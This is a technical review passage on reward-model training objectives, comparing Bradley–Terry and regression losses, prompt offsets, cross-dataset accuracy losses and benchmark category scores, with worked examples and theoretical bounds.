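Moving to another dataset usually changes the prompts, the responses and the annotators together. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies reward models trained on a weaker model's labels, but it also includes models trained on the original labels for comparison. These were 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models trained with a Bradley–Terry loss. Each cell below gives pair accuracy for Llama and then Qwen, averaged over three seeds.

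| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 73.5 / 71.9 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 / 65.4 | 72.6 / 71.3 | 71.5 / 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 / 69.7 | 64.7 / 63.0 | 77.3 / 77.4 |

The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 18.4 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on its own test set. But Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict, and even a Llama model trained on it reached only 72.6%. The HelpSteer3 model scored 11.7 points lower than that model, which is a better estimate of the accuracy lost from the change of dataset.

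The ID–OOD gap can also understate the accuracy lost on unfamiliar data. The Qwen model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored 3.9 points higher on UltraFeedback than on its own test set, so its gap was negative, but it still scored 2.2 points below the Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback.

On these three helpfulness datasets, transferred models were on average about 8.4 points less accurate than models trained on the target data. Le and colleagues report an average loss of 5.2 points across all their transfers, which also include three harmlessness datasets, so the average loss for harmlessness must be only about 2 points. A model that has learned to recognise harmful answers in one harmlessness dataset can apparently do so fairly well in the others.

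The larger losses in helpfulness could come from either the unfamiliar responses or the different labels, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the two. The preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Anthropic's labels are people's choices between two responses, while UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4's ratings. Hong and colleagues avoided differences in labelling by using one gold reward model to label every pair. In their experiment, only the responses from new language models lowered accuracy, by about 6 points.

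### Scores by category

Benchmarks show which subjects reward models are least accurate on, but a low score only shows a loss of accuracy if there is an in-distribution score to compare it with. In June 2025, Malik and colleagues published leading models' RewardBench 2 results by category. The ranges below cover the 17 trained reward models and eight prompted language-model judges they compared. Developers have since released stronger models, so the ranges describe the field in mid-2025.

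| Category | Trained reward models | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 35.0–45.0 | 33.1–55.3 |
| Mathematics | 57.9–70.5 | 53.4–81.1 |
| Factuality | 62.7–81.3 | 56.8–82.9 |
| Ties | 60.6–88.3 | 67.2–85.4 |
| Focus | 76.6–97.6 | 72.9–92.1 |
| Safety | 82.2–96.9 | 72.6–90.9 |

Precise instruction following was by far the weakest category. No trained reward model scored above 45%, where random guessing scores 25%. The correct answers depend on small constraints, and a general impression of quality doesn't show whether a response meets them. The best judges did better than the best trained reward models on this category and on mathematics, but worse on safety and focus.

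In the 2024 results on *RMB*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest pair accuracy for helpfulness (83.8%) and GPT-4o the highest for harmlessness (81.4%). Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 65.3% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. It came 14th of 19 overall, but sixth on RewardBench 2 in Malik and colleagues' comparison. Unfamiliar data therefore lowers some models' accuracy more than others', and a high score on one new benchmark is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

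Comparisons published in 2026 contain similar reversals. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists Eurus-RM-7B well ahead of Starling-RM-34B on RewardBench 2, at 58.1 to 45.5, but behind it on RMB, at 65.5 to 72.0. Both are early open models, so their scores don't represent the best current reward models.

Progress is also hard to track across papers because researchers calculate scores with the same name differently. *RM-OPD* splits each four-response question in RewardBench 2 into three pairs, which makes the task easier. *Beyond Rubrics* leaves out the Ties category. *Diffusion Reward Models* lists 67.1 as InternLM2-7B-Reward's pairwise result on RMB, but that number matches the model's overall score on the original leaderboard. Its pairwise scores there were 78.2 for helpfulness and 71.2 for harmlessness.

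*VERA* (2026) reports the largest recent loss of accuracy in a whole category, which came from a change in training. Its method repeatedly adapts language-model judges to new preference data, in this case judgements from the JudgeLM dataset and human votes from Chatbot Arena. Neither the data nor the method specifically targeted safety. After adaptation, accuracy on the Safety category of RewardBench 2 fell from 81.4% to 50.4% for an 8-billion-parameter judge and from 81.1% to 57.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Scores in the other five categories rose.

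Faulty labels can't explain a fall of that size. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags six of the 450 items in the Safety category (1.3%), including one that treats a refusal to write a *Game of Thrones* script as the correct response. The audit would have had to miss many times that number to account for a 31-point drop. The judges could recognise unsafe answers before the adaptation, so the new training must have weakened an ability they already had. A developer could easily overlook this, because with six equally weighted categories, a 31-point fall in one lowers the overall average by only about 5 points, and gains in the other five can offset it completely.

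## What does each training objective determine, and what does it leave free?

Bradley–Terry training determines the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, but not the overall level of those scores. Regression on ratings determines both.

### The prompt offset

Take any reward model r and add an amount c(x), which may differ from prompt to prompt, to every score for prompt x. Call the result r′. For any two responses y₁ and y₂ to that prompt,

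r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on this difference, and pair accuracy depends only on its sign, so r and r′ have the same loss and the same pair accuracy.

Collecting more pairs doesn't determine the offset, because it cancels in every pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that ranking more than two responses at a time also leaves the offset free, at least under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists. It also proves that the offset doesn't change which policy is best in reinforcement learning with the usual penalty, because it adds the same amount, c(x), to every policy's average reward on prompt x.

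The Bradley–Terry loss determines the size of each score difference as well as its sign. If people prefer y₁ to y₂ 73.1% of the time, the loss is lowest when y₁ scores 1 point higher, because σ(1) = 0.731. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that if a set of scores matches all the preference rates, it is unique up to an added constant.

Such scores exist only if the preferences are consistent around every loop of comparisons. Suppose people prefer y₁ to y₂ 73.1% of the time and y₂ to a third response, y₃, equally often. Then y₁ must score 2 points above y₃, and people should prefer it 88.1% of the time. If they prefer it only 73.1% of the time, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, and training produces scores that fit them only approximately. Even scores that fit every comparison may not measure quality alone, because a consistent preference for short answers also becomes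 part of the scores.

### What regression adds

Suppose a prompt has n responses. Let rⱼ be the score of response j, hⱼ its rating and eⱼ = rⱼ − hⱼ its error, and let a bar mean the average over the prompt's responses. The regression loss for the prompt then splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)².

The split is exact because the deviations eⱼ − ē sum to zero and ē = r̄ − h̄. The first part is the within-prompt error, and the second is the squared error in the prompt's mean. Adding c to every score raises every error and their average by c, so the first part stays the same. The second becomes (r̄ + c − h̄)², which is zero only when c = h̄ − r̄. Regression therefore sets the offset so that the prompt's average score equals its average rating.

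The first part is itself a pairwise objective. With two responses, it equals (score difference − rating difference)² / 4, and with more, it is a weighted sum of the same squares over all pairs. A researcher can therefore turn regression into a pairwise objective by deleting the mean term. Comparing regression with and without this term is a cleaner experiment than comparing it with Bradley–Terry training, which usually also changes the labels and the shape of the loss.

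Binary classification also fixes the offset, by a slightly different rule. The best offset for a prompt makes the predicted probabilities for its responses add up to the number labelled correct.

Whether the fixed offset is useful depends on the labels. If a developer converts preferences into pointwise labels by giving each chosen response a 1 and each rejected response a 0, the average label is 0.5 for every prompt, so the labels contain no information about which prompts have better responses. Training fixes the offset only for prompts in the training data. On a new prompt, the offset is a prediction and can be wrong.

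### An example with four responses

Suppose people rate two responses to prompt A as 4 and 3, and two responses to prompt B as 2 and 1. Model 1 reproduces these ratings exactly. Model 2 gives the same scores on prompt A but adds 5 to both scores on prompt B.

| | Rating | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, better response | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Prompt A, worse response | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt B, better response | 2 | 2 | 7 |
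| Prompt B, worse response | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Pair accuracy | | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry loss per pair | | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Mean squared error | | 0 | 12.5 |
| Mean rating of the two highest-scoring responses | | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Both models pick the better response to each prompt. But if a developer keeps the two highest-scoring of the four responses, model 1 selects both of prompt A's and model 2 selects both of prompt B's. Model 2's selection has a mean rating of 1.5, below the 2.5 expected from choosing at random. If the offset were 1.5 instead of 5, prompt B's responses would score 3.5 and 2.5, and only one would be in the top two.

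The offset does not affect best-of-n or a comparison of two policies on the same prompts. It matters when a developer keeps the highest-scoring fraction of a dataset or applies one cut-off to every prompt, as with the translated safety responses above.

The free offset also matters when a developer combines several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that if each Bradley–Terry model has its own offset for a prompt, taking the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless. Suppose one of three models scores every response to a prompt between 0 and 1, another between 5 and 6, and the last between 10 and 11. The minimum is always the first model's score and the median is always the second's, so each rule discards the other two models' scores. Averaging is safe because it combines the three offsets into one that is the same for every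 response to the prompt.

Eisenstein and colleagues made different models' scores comparable on the same prompt by adding a small multiple of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the loss, where y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses. This term pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. Scores on different prompts are still not comparable, because a pair of excellent answers has the same target average as a pair of poor ones. They note that models trained on pointwise labels don't need this adjustment.

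Comparisons can set the offset to a meaningful value if people compare responses to different prompts, because the two prompts' offsets then don't cancel. According to *Reviving The Classics* (2025), this requires human judgements to reflect a single scale of quality across all prompts. That is plausible for two wordings of the same question, but the reward may change so sharply from one prompt to another that what a model learns on some prompts doesn't transfer to the rest.

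### Free offsets are not random

A Bradley–Terry model can mathematically have any offsets, but the offsets of real models follow a pattern. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models, and scored them with three Bradley–Terry reward models. They then used a linear model to predict each prompt's average score from a numerical representation of the prompt's text. For the OpenAssistant reward model, the linear model explained 46% to 59% of the variance on prompts not used to fit it. Part of that came from differences between subjects such as coding and chat, but within a single subject the predictions still explained 19% to 50%.

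Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that there are two reasons. Preference datasets contain many prompts with few responses each, so a network may generalise most easily by using one scale for all prompts. Some kinds of response, such as refusals, may also lose on most prompts, which would give them low scores everywhere.

Being predictable doesn't make an offset right. A model that added a point for every question about cooking would have perfectly predictable offsets.

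### Training with correct, permuted and omitted means

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) directly tests whether the mean term in the regression loss improves selection across prompts. It pools the responses to many prompts, keeps the highest-scoring fraction (30% in the main analysis) and reports the average rating of those kept. It reports pair accuracy separately.

The experiment used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,239 prompts from HelpSteer. Each prompt in this dataset has four responses, and one annotator rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The models were trained with three versions of the loss. The first was ordinary regression, in which each prompt's mean score had to match its mean rating. The second permuted the mean ratings, so that each prompt's mean score had to match the mean rating of some other prompt. The third omitted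 the term for the mean, which leaves a pairwise objective. Each version was run with five seeds, with matched starting weights and data order, and the models were tested on 1,123 held-out prompts.

| Model size and mean target | Pair accuracy | Mean rating of the 30% kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7B, permuted | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| 1.7B, omitted | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| 0.6B, correct | 73.4% | 3.297 |
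| 0.6B, permuted | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6B, omitted | 74.2% | 3.202 |

At 1.7 billion parameters, the omitted-mean model had the highest pair accuracy, but the responses it selected were rated 0.118 points lower than the correct-mean model's (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). Random selection would give a mean rating of 2.850, so using the correct means increased the gain over random selection by about a third. At both sizes, the correct-mean model selected better responses than both alternatives in every matched pair of seeds.

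The loss with permuted means had the same form as ordinary regression and also fixed an offset for every prompt, but the model trained on it selected about as badly as the model with no mean term. The gain therefore comes from the information in the ratings rather than from having a target offset.

The omitted-mean model had higher pair accuracy at both sizes, though by less than one point. One possible reason is that training on score differences alone devotes none of the network's capacity to predicting how good a prompt's responses are overall.

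### Testing on a different dataset

In that experiment, the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained models on HelpSteer2 and tested them on HelpSteer, which differs in where the responses came from, who rated them and how. They used 6,667 of the pairs for which Wang and colleagues had collected both ratings and preferences. The table shows the 1.7-billion-parameter models' results, averaged over five seeds.

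| Training objective | Pair accuracy, held-out HelpSteer2 | Pair accuracy, HelpSteer | Mean rating of the 30% kept, HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, correct means | 74.5% | 68.1% | 3.222 |
| Regression, permuted means | 76% | 66.4% | 3.144 |
| Regression, omitted means | 77% | 65.0% | 3.162 |
| Bradley–Terry | 74.8% | 66.8% | 3.042 |
| Bradley–Terry with a rating margin | 75% | 66.8% | 3.072 |
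| Regression on labels of 1 (chosen) and 0 (rejected) | 75.3% | 62.9% | 3.054 |

The three regression models with different mean targets ranked in opposite orders on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer. The model trained without the means had the best pair accuracy on HelpSteer2 and the worst of the three on HelpSteer. Its gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was about 12 points, compared with about 6 for the model trained with correct means. Both models learned from the same ratings, so this is evidence that a pointwise objective can generalise better even when the test compares responses within a prompt.

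The main reservation is that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tuned the training settings for ordinary regression and for Bradley–Terry, but reused the regression settings for the permuted and omitted means. Settings can matter as much as the objective. When they trained the Bradley–Terry model with the regression settings, its accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs rose from 75% to 77%, a larger difference than that between the two tuned models.

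The comparison with Bradley–Terry is less clear. The correct-mean model was 1.3 points more accurate on HelpSteer pairs, but the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 3.3, and individual Bradley–Terry seeds ranged from 62.5% to 71.4%. The contrast was larger at 0.6 billion parameters, where Bradley–Terry was more accurate than regression on HelpSteer2 pairs (73% versus 69%) but less accurate on HelpSteer pairs (63.2% versus 69.1%). However, the Bradley–Terry models were trained on preferences and the regression models on ratings. The HelpSteer test pairs are also labelled from ratings, which gave the regression models an advantage unrelated to the loss.

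Regression's advantage over Bradley–Terry was much clearer when selecting across prompts than within them. When selecting the best of four responses to each prompt, the 1.7-billion-parameter correct-mean model chose responses rated only 0.016 points higher than the Bradley–Terry model's choices, a difference well within the error. When selecting the top 30% of the whole pool, it chose responses rated 0.180 points higher (0.124 to 0.244).

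Regression on labels of 1 and 0 selected about as badly as Bradley–Terry. Although the objective is pointwise, the targets in every pair average 0.5. A pointwise loss therefore makes scores comparable across prompts only if the labels are comparable too.

In HelpSteer2, two responses to the same prompt have ratings no more alike than two responses to different prompts, so a network can't learn that some prompts tend to get better responses. But it can still learn what a good response looks like in absolute terms, because the mean of a pair's ratings shows whether the two responses were both good, both bad or in between. That may be why the correct means also improved pair accuracy on HelpSteer.

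Regression reduced the unwanted variation in scores between unfamiliar prompts but left much of it in place. On new HelpSteer2 prompts, 54% of the variation in the 1.7-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model's scores was between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. The share was 33% for the regression model and about zero for the human ratings.

Some of these results also can't be fully checked, because Modrzejewski and Radzikowski lost the weights of the 1.7-billion-parameter permuted-mean and omitted-mean models after scoring. Retrained versions again selected worse responses than the correct-mean model, but ordered 15% to 19% of the pairs differently from the originals. The models from the HelpSteer training experiment still exist.

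### Removing the offset from finished models

If a Bradley–Terry model's offsets were only noise, removing them should improve selection across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with reference centring, which subtracts the average score of a set of reference responses from the score of every candidate response to the same prompt. Because every candidate's score changes by the same amount, rankings within a prompt stay the same. They used two small language models to generate 12 extra responses to each of 378 HelpSteer prompts as references. The table shows the effect on six public reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

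| Reward model | Objective | Mean rating of the 30% kept, original scores | Change after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | pairwise | 3.27 | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | pairwise | 3.24 | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B | pairwise | 3.20 | −0.148 |
| ArmoRM-8B | pointwise | 3.33 | −0.128 |
| URM-8B | pointwise | 3.28 | −0.150 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | pointwise | 3.31 | −0.066 |

Centring made the selection worse for all six models, and the pairwise models lost about twice as much on average as the pointwise ones. The pairwise models' average scores for each prompt contained useful information about which prompts had good responses, although the Bradley–Terry loss didn't require this. After centring, fewer of the selected responses came from the prompts with the best-rated candidates, and more came from the prompts with the worst-rated ones.

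The pointwise models selected slightly better responses with their original scores. That isn't good evidence for the pointwise objective, because ArmoRM and DPA were trained on HelpSteer ratings.

Pair accuracy matters little for this kind of selection. If each model kept its own ordering of every prompt's responses but took the ideal number from each prompt, the mean rating of the selection would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Then correcting all the remaining ordering errors would add only 0.04 to 0.06. These limits come from single annotators' ratings, so part of the possible gain is noise that no model could predict, but the difference between the two gains is large.

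The result mostly held for other tasks. On IFEval, which checks by program whether responses follow explicit instructions, centring lowered the pass rate of selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. On a set of news summaries, it lowered quality for five of the six models, though one of those drops was within the error. It also lowered the helpfulness of the responses selected by two prompted judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The size of the loss depended on which language models wrote the reference responses, so centring doesn't isolate the offset exactly. It also removes real differences in how well those models answer each prompt.

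A model trained specifically for comparisons across prompts did no better on HelpSteer. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a pointwise model on 186,000 responses from real chatbot conversations. A language model labelled each response by rating the user's next message on a four-level scale from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The reward model learned the probability that a response would exceed each level, and these probabilities add up to a score between 1 and 4. It was much better than conventional reward models at separating well-received from badly received responses to different prompts, but that test used the same kind of label as its training data. On HelpSteer, the responses it selected had an average helpfulness rating of 3.24, within the range of the six models above.

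Cut-offs transfer poorly between datasets for both kinds of model. For five of the six public models, including all three pointwise ones, a cut-off set to keep 30% of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2. Some of the extra responses may be good enough to keep, since the two datasets contain responses from different sources. Even so, a developer who wants a fixed amount of data should choose a new cut-off for each dataset.

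The practical value of better selection is also unproven. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on data filtered by original scores and by centred scores. The two filtered datasets differed substantially, but judges preferred neither model. The judges often contradicted themselves when the order of the answers changed, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

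Which objective generalises better therefore depends on whether the test compares responses to the same prompt or across prompts. Across prompts, regression on correct ratings beat every pairwise alternative in these experiments, at both model sizes and on both training sets. Within a prompt, the pairwise omitted-mean models did better on data from the training source, but the correct-mean models did better after the change of dataset. The free offset has no effect on pair accuracy, so this reversal must come from how well models trained on each objective learn the score differences, which depends on the number of labels and how noisy they are.

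## When does theory predict that one objective will rank better?

Theory predicts that pairwise training will rank better when prompts differ in ways that the reward model can't represent, because those differences cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared. It predicts that pointwise training will rank better when the responses to each training prompt rarely differ in the features that decide quality, because the model must then learn from differences between prompts. Most formal results assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, so they cover only part of what happens on unfamiliar data.

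### Two examples with response length

Suppose a reward model scores a response using only its length, as slope × length + constant. The training data has two prompts with two responses each.

| | Length | Rating | Pointwise score (slope +1.4) | Pairwise score (slope −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, shorter response | 4 | 9 | 7.4 | −4 |
| Prompt A, longer response | 5 | 8 | 8.8 | −5 |
| Prompt B, shorter response | 1 | 4 | 3.2 | −1 |
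| Prompt B, longer response | 2 | 3 | 4.6 | −2 |

The shorter response has the higher rating on both prompts. But prompt A has longer responses and higher ratings than prompt B, so the line that best fits all four ratings slopes upwards and ranks both pairs wrongly. Regression on rating differences uses only the comparisons within each prompt, where one extra unit of length goes with a rating one point lower, so its slope is −1 and it ranks both pairs correctly. The Bradley–Terry loss would also give a negative slope, because the shorter response wins both comparisons.

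The pointwise slope is a weighted average of the slope between prompts and the slope within them. The line through the two prompts' averages rises by 5/3 per unit of length, while the slope within prompts is −1. Because 90% of the variation in length is between prompts, the pointwise slope is 0.9 × 5/3 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.4. Statisticians call this reversal of sign Simpson's paradox.

Pointwise training goes wrong here only because the model can't represent the difference between the prompts. The ratings equal 13 − length on prompt A and 5 − length on prompt B. A model with a separate constant for each prompt would fit all four ratings exactly, with a slope of −1 on length.

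Now suppose that the two responses to each training prompt have the same length. Prompt C has two responses of length 2, with ratings of 3 and 5, and prompt D has two responses of length 6, with ratings of 7 and 9. Length cancels in every comparison, so the pairwise loss is the same for every slope. Pairwise training therefore leaves the slope at its starting value, or moves it to zero if the loss penalises large weights. Pointwise training can use the difference between the prompts' average ratings, 4 and 8, and learns a slope of +1.

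If the test pairs have unequal lengths and the longer response is usually better, the pointwise model ranks them well. A pairwise model with a slope of zero gives both responses in each pair the same score, so its accuracy is 50%. But the pointwise model succeeds only if the relation between length and rating across prompts also holds among responses to the same prompt. Prompt D may have higher ratings because its question was easier, not because its answers were longer. If longer answers to the same question are usually worse, the pointwise model ranks fewer than half of the test pairs correctly.

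### Rewards with a prompt offset

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, give a general theory that covers both situations. Their training data has n prompts with m sampled responses to each, and every response has a numerical rating. They assume that the true reward has the form

r*(x, y) = f*(x, y) + b*(x).

The reward model can represent f*, but may not be able to represent b*, an offset that all responses to prompt x share. In the example with prompts A and B, f* is minus the length, and b* is 13 for A and 5 for B.

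The theory compares two ways of learning from the same ratings. Value regression is ordinary pointwise regression. Value-difference regression is a pairwise objective that takes every pair of responses to a prompt and uses the loss

[(score₁ − score₂) − (rating₁ − rating₂)]².

For a fixed number of responses per prompt, this is a constant multiple of the regression loss without its mean term. Both methods use the same labels, so any difference between their results comes from the loss.

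To measure error, Lee and colleagues subtract each prompt's average from both the model's scores and the true rewards, then take the mean squared difference. A prompt offset therefore doesn't count as an error. A small error also limits the regret, which is the true reward lost on average by picking the model's top-scoring response instead of the best one:

regret ≤ 2 × √(C − 1) × √error.

C depends on how often the training data includes the responses that a model might pick. It is the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability that a single training sample includes the rarest response that any candidate model would rank highest for that prompt. If p is 0.01 for every prompt, C is 100 and the regret could be about 20 times the root-mean-square error. The guarantee is therefore weak for both methods when some of the responses that a model might pick are rare in the training data.

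### Choosing from a finite set of models

The simplest case is one in which training picks the best of K candidate scoring functions. Let F be the largest absolute score that any candidate gives, R the largest absolute rating, and σ² the variance of the noise in the ratings. The approximation error ε is the lowest mean squared error that any candidate achieves against the true reward. Leaving out constant factors other than the 2 in front of ε, each of these bounds on the error holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

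value regression: 2ε + [(F² + FR)/n + σ²/(nm)] × log(K/δ)

value-difference regression: [F²/n + (σ² + FR)/(nm)] × log(K/δ).

The approximation error appears only in the bound for value regression, and more data doesn't reduce it. In the example with prompts A and B, even the best line has a mean squared error of 1.6. Lee and colleagues show that a more elaborate pointwise method can reduce the term from 2ε to ε, but doesn't remove it.

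The FR term is large when prompt offsets make the ratings vary much more than the scores of responses to a single prompt. Value regression divides this term by the number of prompts, while value-difference regression divides it by the total number of ratings, which makes it eight times smaller when each prompt has eight responses. All responses to a prompt share its offset, so taking differences removes the offset, but rating more responses doesn't average it out.

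Both bounds contain the F²/n term, because more responses to the same prompts provide no information about other prompts. Both also contain the noise term σ²/(nm), which every additional rating reduces.

These bounds are upper limits, so a lower bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. But Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which value regression is certain to fail as the data grows. It has two equally common prompts and two possible responses, Y and Z. With R set to 16, the rewards are:

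| | Reward of Y | Reward of Z | Share of sampled responses that are Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 14 | 12 | 25% |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | 0 | 75% |

Y is better than Z by 2 points on both prompts. But most samples of Y come from prompt 2, where both rewards are low, so the average reward in the training data is 5 for Y and 9 for Z. Training chooses between two candidate reward models that ignore the prompt. One correctly ranks Y above Z, with scores of 2 and 0. The other ranks Z above Y, with scores of 9 and 5. The correct model has a mean squared error of 72 and the incorrect one has 27, so minimising squared error selects the incorrect model.

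After 100 draws of a prompt, value regression has a more than 99.9% chance of picking the wrong candidate, and more data increases that chance. When it picks wrong, it loses 2 points of reward on every prompt. Value-difference regression picks the correct candidate as soon as one draw includes both Y and Z. If each draw has at least two responses, the chance that this happens within ten draws is above 99%.

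The failure occurs only if the offset is correlated with the kind of response in the data and the model can't represent the offset. The first condition is necessary because Y would have had the higher average if both responses had been equally common on each prompt. On the second, a language model can predict part of the offset from the prompt, as the work on predicting average scores from the prompt's text showed. The size of the pairwise advantage therefore depends on how much of the offset a large reward model can't represent, which is an empirical question.

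### Linear scorers

A standard reward model ends in a linear layer, so linear scorers are closer to practice, although training usually adjusts the network beneath that layer too. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of d features. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, and given enough prompts, the bounds on the error are:

value regression: ε + ε₁d/n + ε₂d/n² + σ²d/(nm) + R²α²d/(nm)²

value-difference regression: σ²d′/(nm) + R²α′²d′/(nm)².

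The terms with ε, ε₁ and ε₂ come from misspecification, and all three are zero if a linear scorer can represent the true reward exactly. The first is the part of the reward that no linear scorer can represent. The other two arise because this part disturbs the estimated weights, much as noise would. Some of the disturbance is shared by all responses to a prompt, so only more prompts can reduce it.

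The σ² terms come from noise in the ratings. Here d′, which is at most d, is the number of independent directions in which features differ between responses to the same prompt. In the equal-length example, length isn't one of these directions.

The last term depends on how unevenly the data covers the features. The number α is large if some feature vectors are rare and extreme compared with the typical ones, and α′ measures the same thing for differences between responses to one prompt. Either can be much larger than the other:

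- Suppose there is one prompt, and a response's only feature is 2 for 1% of responses and 1 for the rest. About 98% of pairs have identical features and provide no information about the weight, but every single rating does. Here α′² is about 50 and α² is about 4.
- Suppose instead that one feature is 1 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the others, and another feature is +1 or −1 at random for each response. The rare prompt feature makes value regression harder but cancels from differences. Here α² is about 50 and α′² is 2.

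If a linear scorer can represent the true reward, Lee and colleagues also give a sharper bound for value regression, whose noise term is no larger than that for value-difference regression. The choice between the two therefore trades bias against variance. Taking differences removes the bias from offsets the scorer cannot represent, but also discards the information in the prompts' average ratings, which can make the estimated weights less precise.

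### Testing the trade-off

Lee and colleagues varied the two sides of this trade-off separately in a simulation. In the version below, the part of the reward that differed between responses depended on whether one feature was positive or negative. Most of each prompt's sampled responses had the same sign, and a small share had the other. Lee and colleagues also added an offset of varying size to each prompt. They fitted linear scorers with 15 weights to 200 prompts with eight responses each.

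The table shows the regret of value regression minus that of value-difference regression, so positive numbers mean the pairwise objective has lower regret. The offset's size is its root mean square relative to that of the rest of the reward.

| Share of responses with the less common sign | No offset | Offset 0.25 | Offset 0.5 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
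| 2% | −0.004 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.059 | 0.198 |
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The top row is like the equal-length example in that no training pair differed in the sign that mattered. The pointwise objective did far better there, even with the largest offset. When 2% of responses had the other sign, about 4% of pairs differed in it, and the pointwise advantage almost disappeared. An offset half the size of the rest of the reward then put the pairwise objective clearly ahead. In the bottom row, offsets did almost no harm because the sampled responses no longer depended on the prompt.

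The small pointwise advantage in the middle rows may not apply to larger models. The simulation had more than 100 ratings per weight, so a few informative pairs were enough. A reward model with thousands of features usually has much less data per feature.

How much responses varied within prompts mattered less than whether they varied in the feature that determined the reward. When 2% of responses had the less common sign and there was no offset, the two methods had the same regret if the reward depended on a different feature that varied freely. Value regression had lower regret only when the reward depended at least partly on the feature that rarely varied.

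Lee and colleagues also mixed the two losses, choosing the mixture that best predicted rating differences on held-out prompts. Its regret was close to that of the better objective in every row except the top one. In that row, the held-out pairs had the same gap as the training pairs, so testing on them couldn't reveal that the model had failed to learn the feature. A developer who selects models on in-distribution pairs has the same problem.

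They then tested both objectives on real language-model responses. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from seven datasets, and three public reward models supplied the ratings. The scorers were linear functions of 3,072 numbers from the language model's last layer, which stayed fixed. Scorers for both objectives were trained on the same 800 prompts. For each of the 200 held-out prompts, they picked the response they scored highest out of the 1,000.

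With 512 rated responses per training prompt, value-difference regression had lower regret for all three sources of ratings:

| Source of the ratings | Reduction in regret |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 13.0% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 24.0% |

The advantage was statistically clear for all three with 64 or more responses per prompt, but not with fewer. Most preference datasets have far fewer than that, typically two to four. With two responses per prompt, the experiment had only 1,600 ratings for 3,072 features, so noise in the estimated weights may have mattered more than bias from offsets. The experiment didn't isolate the cause.

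The largest gain came with ratings from ArmoRM, which is a pointwise model. If arbitrary offsets in the ratings were the main reason for the pairwise advantage, the Skywork models would have been more likely to show the largest gain, because their training does not constrain the offsets.

A smaller test used reward models to guide a search for solutions to competition mathematics problems. With a linear scorer, the search answered 16 of 100 problems correctly when the model was trained on preferences and 15 when it was trained by regression on the numerical values. With a small neural network, the results were 13 and 10. These differences come from a single run of the search and are too small to favour either objective.

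### What carries over to unfamiliar data

The bounds assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as training prompts, and they average the error over the kinds of response in the training data. So they don't limit how much accuracy a model can lose on a new dataset.

The offsets, however, cancel algebraically for any data. Suppose that in a new dataset, prompts with longer responses have lower ratings, but shorter responses to the same prompt are still better. The pointwise model from the first example still has a slope of +1.4, which came from a correlation that no longer exists, so it still orders pairs wrongly. The pairwise slope of −1 is right for both datasets. Pairwise training should therefore have an advantage when a shift changes the prompts' overall ratings but not what makes one response better than another.

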